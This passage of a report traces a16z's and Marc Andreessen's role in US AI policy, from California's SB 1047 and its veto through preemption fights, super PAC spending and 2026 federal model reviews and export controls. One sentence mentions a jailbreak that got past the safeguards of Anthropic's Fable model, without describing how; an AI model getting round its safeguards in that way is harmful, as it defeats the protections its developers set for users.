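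On 15 August an Assembly committee amended the bill to remove the criminal penalty for perjury, replace "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", and exempt anyone who spent less than $10 million modifying a covered model. The amendments addressed several of Ramaswamy's complaints, but Anthropic had asked for similar changes in July, and Wiener gave Anthropic much of the credit. Anthropic then took a more favourable view of the bill, while a16z continued to oppose it.

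### The other opponents and the veto

a16z hired one of Governor Gavin Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist and urged voters to contact their representatives. *Lies and deception* also traces how its arguments may have spread. Fei-Fei Li, a celebrated AI researcher at Stanford, wrote in *Fortune* that the bill's "kill switch" would devastate open-source developers, without disclosing that a16z had invested in Li's own company. Eight members of Congress, including Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, then wrote to Newsom against the bill. Nancy Pelosi cited both Li and the members, and OpenAI cited Pelosi and the members.

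All this happened in August, within three weeks of Ramaswamy's letter. It is the best evidence that a16z's arguments reached people outside the firm, but it doesn't prove that Li got her arguments from a16z. She has spent her career in academic research, which depends on open models, and had her own reasons to dislike the bill.

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, contrary to what the Little Tech theory predicted. Of the large companies, only Musk's xAI and, eventually, Anthropic supported it. Scott Alexander pointed this out on the blog Astral Codex Ten, in an account based on anonymous sources who had worked for the bill. A defender of a16z could reply that large companies may want a federal licence that keeps out competitors and still object to a state law that makes them liable. That may well be true, but then SB 1047 was a poor example of regulatory capture.

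Both houses passed SB 1047 by roughly three to one, and Californians favoured it by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and computing power when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He thought it could give the public "a false sense of security", and that the state should look at a system's actual risks, whatever its size.

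a16z had argued almost the opposite, that the bill would catch too many small developers. Alexander doubted that anyone sincerely opposed it for leaving small models out, and took the message to be cover for a favour to donors. He suspected Ron Conway, an investor who had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021 and who reportedly lobbied against SB 1047. He called a16z's campaign the most public and least honest, but judged that the firm was "only one of several major players", perhaps not the one with the most influence.

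Alexander was guessing about Newsom's motives, and his sources had just lost. But they had every reason to blame a16z, and he still ranked its influence below that of others. a16z probably helped turn an obscure state bill into a national controversy, which made a veto easier. But OpenAI, Google, Meta, Pelosi and some of Newsom's own donors were also asking for a veto, and he could well have vetoed the bill even if a16z had stayed out of it.

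### Overriding the states

From 2025 the industry pursued a more ambitious aim, federal preemption, in which Congress would override state AI laws. a16z argued that Washington should regulate how companies develop models, while states should regulate only harmful uses within their borders. Congress had passed no law on developing advanced models, so overriding state laws without replacing them would have left almost no binding rules.

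In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that barred states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. a16z supported this moratorium, as did Meta, Google, other large companies and the Republican leadership, and Senator Ted Cruz led the effort to pass it in the Senate. State attorneys general from both parties opposed it, as did many Republican governors. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted to protect children and her state's musicians, whose voices AI can imitate. She negotiated a shorter version with Cruz, then abandoned it, and on 1 July the Republican-controlled Senate removed the moratorium from the bill by 99 votes to 1. The vote overstates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters voted to remove the measure once they knew they had lost.

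After a second attempt in Congress failed that autumn, Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. A president cannot repeal state laws, so he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous and to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them.

a16z's access is easier to see here than in the moratorium. David Sacks, the White House adviser who championed the order, worked with Sriram Krishnan, who had been a partner at a16z until shortly before joining the administration. The firm had argued for the same policy for months. But Sacks was a technology investor who already held these views, and OpenAI had asked the White House in March 2025 to shield developers from state laws. Krishnan's job shows that a16z's arguments had a way into the White House, though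 not that they changed anyone's mind there.

Meanwhile the states kept legislating. Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, a year to the day after vetoing SB 1047. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. It has no shutdown rule and does not require outside audits. The legislature based it partly on recommendations from a panel that Newsom had appointed after the veto and that Li helped lead. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, negotiated changes to a similar bill, the RAISE Act, that brought it closer to California's law, and signed it in December 2025, days after Trump's order. The opponents of SB 1047 had won a year's delay and a milder law, but the country's two main technology states now had rules for the most capable models.

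### Leading the Future

By then a16z was also trying to influence who wrote the laws. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) reported that Leading the Future, a network of super PACs with about $100 million in backing, had launched that August. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. The network was modeled on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that a16z had helped to fund, which spent heavily against unfriendly candidates in 2024 and supported friendly ones in both parties.

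*Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) cites federal filings showing that Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $25 million to a super PAC network. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. The network wants light regulation and a single national standard. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given millions more to an associated non-profit, on condition that the money not be spent on elections.

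Leading the Future's first big target was Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who had co-written the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. He lost the Democratic primary in June 2026, after the network spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge put the two groups' combined spending slightly lower, at $21.3 million.

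It was an odd victory for Andreessen's side. Stan (2026) pointed out in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Outside groups spent over $40 million on the race, so some $17 million came from neither network, and Bores lost even though nearly twice as much AI money was spent supporting him as opposing him. The spending may have mattered more as a warning to legislators, who now know that sponsoring an AI bill could bring millions of dollars in attack advertisements, but also that Public First might pay for their defence.

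After the primary, Leading the Future became cautious. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. The most spent on a competitive race was in South Carolina, where its Republican arm and a super PAC that promotes data centres spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham's campaign for the Senate. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, called Graham "Data Center Darline" and won 51.1% to 46.7%. In Montana, the network spent $590,428 on Aaron Flint, a Republican candidate for the House, who conceded after trailing by almost six points.

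Some of the totals in news reports cover much more than Andreessen's side. The $79 million figure covers all AI super PACs, including those that want stricter rules, across 68 House and Senate seats. It excludes state elections, where both sides also put money (Chenoweth, 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*). White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted AI and cryptocurrency together and found that their side had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. Most of the money on the losing side came from cryptocurrency. In White's later tally, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, three defeats account for $58.6 million of Fairshake's spending. White also warns against the win rates that super PACs advertise, because the PACs support many candidates who are certain to win anyway.

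Nobody can say how many votes Leading the Future's money changed. Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes part of their success to anger over data centres. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. People who object to a nearby data centre may have no opinion about safety tests for advanced models, so the results don't measure support for the rules Andreessen opposes. Party seems to have mattered more than money from either Leading the Future or Public First. In Florida, Public First spent $857,426 on Scott Singer, a Republican, and Leading the Future spent $259,574 on Jared Moskowitz, the Democrat who beat him.

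## The testimony: how Andreessen, his supporters and his opponents describe his role

Filings and letters show what a16z asked for and how much it spent, but not why Andreessen turned to Trump or how closely officials listened to him. The only evidence on those questions is testimony, almost all of it from people with a stake in the answers.

### The endorsement

Andreessen had supported Democratic presidential candidates from Bill Clinton in 1996 to Hillary Clinton in 2016. On 16 July 2024, he and Horowitz released a ninety-minute podcast explaining why they now backed Trump. The main reason, as Fortune (2024) reported, was a Treasury proposal to tax unrealized capital gains at 25% a year above a $100 million threshold, which Andreessen called "the final straw". A founder's wealth is mostly shares that are hard to sell, so he expected the tax to force founders to gradually give up ownership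 of their companies.

He then said that Biden's executive order would create "an OPEC of AI", meaning a cartel of large companies, although the order did not license anyone. The two men also complained that Biden's financial regulators were trying to crush cryptocurrency, in which a16z had invested heavily.

Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) quotes Andreessen and Horowitz at length on who would meet them. They had seen Biden's chief of staff, Jeff Zients, his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and his commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, but never got a meeting with Biden. The chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission had turned down at least half a dozen requests. Trump had dinner with them for three hours at his golf club in New Jersey. According to Horowitz, Trump told them that "AI is very scary, but we absolutely have to win", and Andreessen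 said Trump had confirmed his promise to repeal Biden's order.

Mike Masnick, Techdirt's founder and a persistent critic of both men, concludes that they cared about access rather than policy. He also writes that Trump rewrote part of his platform after the dinner. But the promise about the executive order can't have come from that dinner, because Trump had already made it at an Iowa rally in December 2023. Masnick also separates access from policy too sharply, since an investor whose companies depend on regulators has policy reasons for wanting to meet them.

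### What Biden's officials are supposed to have said

After the election Andreessen gave a different main reason for endorsing Trump. On Joe Rogan's podcast in late November 2024, he described a meeting with Biden officials about AI. When Rogan asked what a person does after a meeting like that, Andreessen answered, "You endorse Donald Trump", according to the conservative blog Power Line (2024). In December he told the journalist Bari Weiss that officials had described AI as "a game of two or three big companies working closely with the government", as quoted by MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign group. In that account, officials said the government would protect these companies from competition and dictate what they did. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) reports that he called the meetings "absolutely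 horrifying". In another interview, excerpted by Mind Matters, he dated them to May 2024 and said that he and Horowitz had met "very senior people in the White House".

Andreessen had already given part of this account on the July podcast. He said an official had told him, "verbatim", that the government had classified whole areas of physics in the nuclear era and could do the same to the mathematics behind AI. Congress did make much nuclear research secret by law in 1946, so an official could well have drawn the comparison, either as a threat or as a clumsy answer to a hypothetical question.

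Andreessen's claim that officials described a plan for two or three companies is harder to accept. In July he was still asking whether the administration was creating a cartel on purpose or didn't understand that its order would create one. If officials had told him the plan outright in May, he already knew the answer. Perhaps the question was rhetorical, or he was being careful while Biden was still president. But his later account also fits the theory about large companies and licenses he had published a year before the meetings, and people tend to remember conversations in ways that confirm what they already believed.

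Sam Altman disputed the story. TechCrunch reported that he had been in meetings with officials and other companies and had heard nothing of the kind. But Altman was not describing the meeting Andreessen attended, and as the head of OpenAI he had an obvious reason to deny being promised a protected market. Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI, also described the policy very differently when he spoke to Ezra Klein of *The New York Times* after leaving office. He said the administration had been laying a foundation for its successors to use when much more powerful AI arrived. Klein summed up the policy as asking companies for safety data and leaving everything else voluntary. That fairly describes the administration's public actions, but it doesn't establish what anyone said in private meetings.

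On 4 May 2023, Vice President Harris met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Alphabet, according to Akin Gump's *Vice President Harris and Senior Administration Officials Meet with Tech CEOs* (2023). They discussed transparency, safety testing and security, though smaller developers could reasonably have resented being left out. On 30 July 2024, two weeks after the podcast, the Commerce Department under Raimondo advised against restricting open models for the time being. An administration that wanted only two or three AI companies would probably not have left everyone else free to download and build on Meta's models.

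Horowitz is the only other known witness who supports Andreessen's account, and he has the same investments. David Sacks called the account true in March 2026, but he held no post under Biden. Andreessen probably did hear something that alarmed him, but the evidence that he heard an actual plan is weak.

### Access under Trump

According to The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, Andreessen gave at least $4.5 million to super PACs supporting Trump and, after the election, spent about half his time at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's club in Florida. Weiss, who founded the outlet, disclosed there that Andreessen and his wife were early investors in it. Andreessen told Weiss that every society is an oligarchy. Asked whether he was a turncoat or had left a corrupt old elite for a new one, he said both were true.

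His visits to Mar-a-Lago show that he had the chance to persuade Trump's team. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (February 2026) reported that top White House officials and senior Republican aides in Congress regularly called a16z before anyone else outside government when they were considering a move that could affect companies' AI plans. Its sources were current and former aides, who were in a position to know. The officials and aides called Collin McCune, the firm's chief lobbyist. The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence on government, cites a former White House official who told Bloomberg that McCune could veto any proposal on AI.

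Martin Casado, one of Andreessen's partners, made a similar claim about California at a *Fortune* conference in December 2024. According to Fortune (2024), he said that a venture capitalist is biased and should not drive the debate about AI rules, but that on SB 1047 "I was actually driving the conversation". Casado saw that campaign from the inside, and his remark was partly an admission, but it also flattered his firm, which had just won.

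### What supporters credit him with

James Pethokoukis, who writes about economic policy, says in his introduction to *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism* that if the manifesto contains even a word to disagree with, "I have yet to find it". Pethokoukis was promoting a book on the same theme, which Andreessen had endorsed on its cover. In the interview, Andreessen said that most people like new technology and that he had aimed the manifesto at the elites who set policy and decide what appears in the media.

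Pethokoukis also asked him to defend the claim that slowing AI leads to deaths. Andreessen answered with the example of nuclear power. He said that President Nixon wanted a thousand new reactors by 1980, but that the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission then approved no new plant for forty years, and that millions of people still die each year from the smoke of wood fires in their homes. The example shows why he worries about regulating a technology early. It is much weaker support for his death toll, since most people who cook over wood fires live in poor countries where the American regulator has no authority.

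Nadia Asparouhova, who writes about the culture of the technology industry, made a more careful case in "Tech Strikes Back" (*The New Atlantis*, Winter 2024). Asparouhova argues that the industry lost confidence after 2016, when the public began to blame social media companies for political division and much else, and that some engineers became ashamed of their work. Effective accelerationism presented building things as honorable, a shift in mood that Asparouhova calls "long overdue".

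Asparouhova credits e/acc mostly to its pseudonymous founders and mentions Andreessen as one of several prominent people who joined. The essay treats his 2011 slogan about software eating the world as a symptom of an earlier, vague optimism, when people expected progress without planning for it. Asparouhova finds e/acc juvenile at times and doubts that it has a roadmap. The founders told their followers that they supported work on making AI reliable, whereas Andreessen put "risk management" on his list of enemies.

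Andreessen's warning that regulation protects large companies has won the broadest support. Fortune (2023) examined his example of the banking laws passed after 2008 and concluded that many experts shared the broad outline of his argument, though the bank failures of 2023 had started at smaller banks. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance suggested that AI companies asking for rules might want to crush future competitors. Vance, a former venture capitalist, may have reached this view independently of Andreessen. The same worry appears on the left. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for saying that AI needed no regulation, but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules either.

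### What opponents charge him with

Critics complain that Andreessen attacks people's motives instead of answering their arguments, and they can point to many of his own statements. In July 2023, Fortune reported his view that the goal of heavy compliance rules is to stifle competition. A rule can have that effect without anyone intending it, and it harms a startup just as much either way. When he asked in July 2024 whether Biden's order came from "ignorance" or "malevolence", he left out the possibility that officials understood the order's drawbacks and thought its benefits outweighed them.

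Other critics say he serves his investments. Masnick thinks Andreessen's defense of Little Tech "rang hollow" because he is a director of Meta, which Masnick considers the company most hostile to small rivals. Andreessen doesn't hide his interest and has joked about it. When Ben Thompson brought up guests who promote their own holdings, Andreessen replied that everyone else was "pure as the driven snow", according to Stratechery. Meta's open models did help many startups that could not have trained their own, which complicates the charge.

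A third complaint came from people who liked much of what he wrote. The day after the manifesto appeared, *Axios* said Andreessen would have made a powerful case for the risks of slowing innovation if he had stopped before his list of enemies. It pointed to the fraud trial then under way over the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, where witnesses were describing a company that had ignored risk management. Andreessen's firm had not invested in FTX, but *Axios* warned that reckless founders might use his words as cover.

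Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, offered an alternative in November 2023. He shared Andreessen's belief that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it does harm, but thought AI different from earlier inventions because it could become more intelligent than people and displace them. He proposed speeding up defensive technology first, under the name "d/acc": vaccines, cleaner indoor air, more secure software and better ways to check claims online. He argued that if attacks become harder, society can tolerate more powerful technology with less central control.

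Buterin has given a large sum to the Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter, so he is not a neutral judge of AI risk. His proposal is still a real answer to Andreessen, because it gives people who want progress a reason to care about the order in which technologies are developed. Its weakness is that the same tool often helps both defenders and attackers. An AI that finds security flaws helps the engineers who repair them and the criminals who exploit them, a problem that reached the White House in 2026.

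### The federal turn in 2026

Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company gave it only to about 50 organizations, to fix their own systems. The White House then opposed a plan to extend access to 120. By early May, the administration was discussing government review of new models before release, and Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to provide theirs early. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* pointed out that officials had mocked such reviews when Biden supported them. Casey Newton, who wrote the article, disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

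Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May inviting companies to submit their strongest models for review up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support. Drawing on press accounts, Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Trump called off the signing that day after phone calls from Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, feared that a voluntary review would turn into a license and that a later president could make it compulsory. Kahn does not name Andreessen among the callers.

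The delay lasted less than two weeks. On 2 June Trump signed a version in which the government asks companies to submit models up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, call it a bigger intervention than any earlier federal action on the industry, even though it is voluntary.

Ten days later the administration went much further, imposing export controls on Mythos 5 and on Fable 5, the version Anthropic had just released to the public with extra safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, traces the decision to a phone call from Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Jassy had reportedly told the Treasury secretary about a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable's safeguards. Dario Amodei refused a request to withdraw the models, arguing that the flaw was narrow. Once the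 controls were in force, Anthropic shut off both models worldwide because it could not block only foreign users.

Late in the month, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to customers the White House had vetted, at the government's request. On 26 June, the Commerce Department let roughly 100 American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June but reserved the right to reconsider. In Congress, a Republican and a Democrat had meanwhile drafted a bill that would require the largest developers to publish safety plans and undergo two outside audits a year. The bill would also override state laws on model development for three years. By mid-September, Trump was again saying that AI needed no regulation.

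Any veto McCune may have had over AI policy did not stop Washington from reviewing models before release, which a16z had argued against for years.

### Who was to blame

Many people in the industry concluded that they had brought this on themselves. According to Constantin's *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (2026), executives at leading AI companies told *Politico* that Trump's improvised controls did more damage than anything Biden had proposed. The executives had first-hand knowledge of the controls, which were delaying their own products. Dean Ball, the main author of Trump's 2025 AI plan, who was about to join OpenAI, said that the government's requirements "change constantly and are always a secret". 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* blames the accelerationists for their own troubles, though it also says that Andreessen's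 manifesto only put into words a view that was already spreading.

The argument is that a law would have given officials a published standard to apply and companies a way to appeal. Without one, a rival or an investor could decide the matter with a phone call. This is persuasive about the quality of the decisions but less so about why the government acted, because a president can use export controls whether or not Congress has passed an AI safety law. Trump bypassed his own review process when it was ten days old. It is also unclear whether Congress would have passed anything if a16z had kept quiet.

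The competing explanation is that AI companies frightened the government into acting. In *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, Stan (2026) traces the six months from Amodei's 19,000-word warning to the White House shutdown. Anthropic had told officials that its technology was dangerous, then objected when they treated it that way. Kahn's report that the government gave less attention to who could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable as Mythos, supports this view. But Anthropic was also in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, which could account for the harsher treatment. And officials would have had reason to worry even if Amodei had written nothing, because Mythos was dangerous in the wrong hands. Lau and colleagues report that an early version found more than 10,000 critical flaws in open-source software in one month.

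Masnick (2026) accused the investors who had warned about Biden of cheering when Trump did what they had feared from Biden. That was unfair at least to Sacks, who wrote in late June that the country was abandoning a pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI+* (2026). Other investors objected mainly to the uncertainty. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told *Axios* that he supported clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target".

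Andreessen is now a member of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)*, a podcast episode in which he discusses who will bear the costs of AI and what government should do about them. He remains optimistic. In *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026), which a16z posted on 20 May, he predicted that AI's long-term effects would be overwhelmingly positive despite growing public fear. Trump called off the signing on 21 May and signed the shorter version on 2 June.
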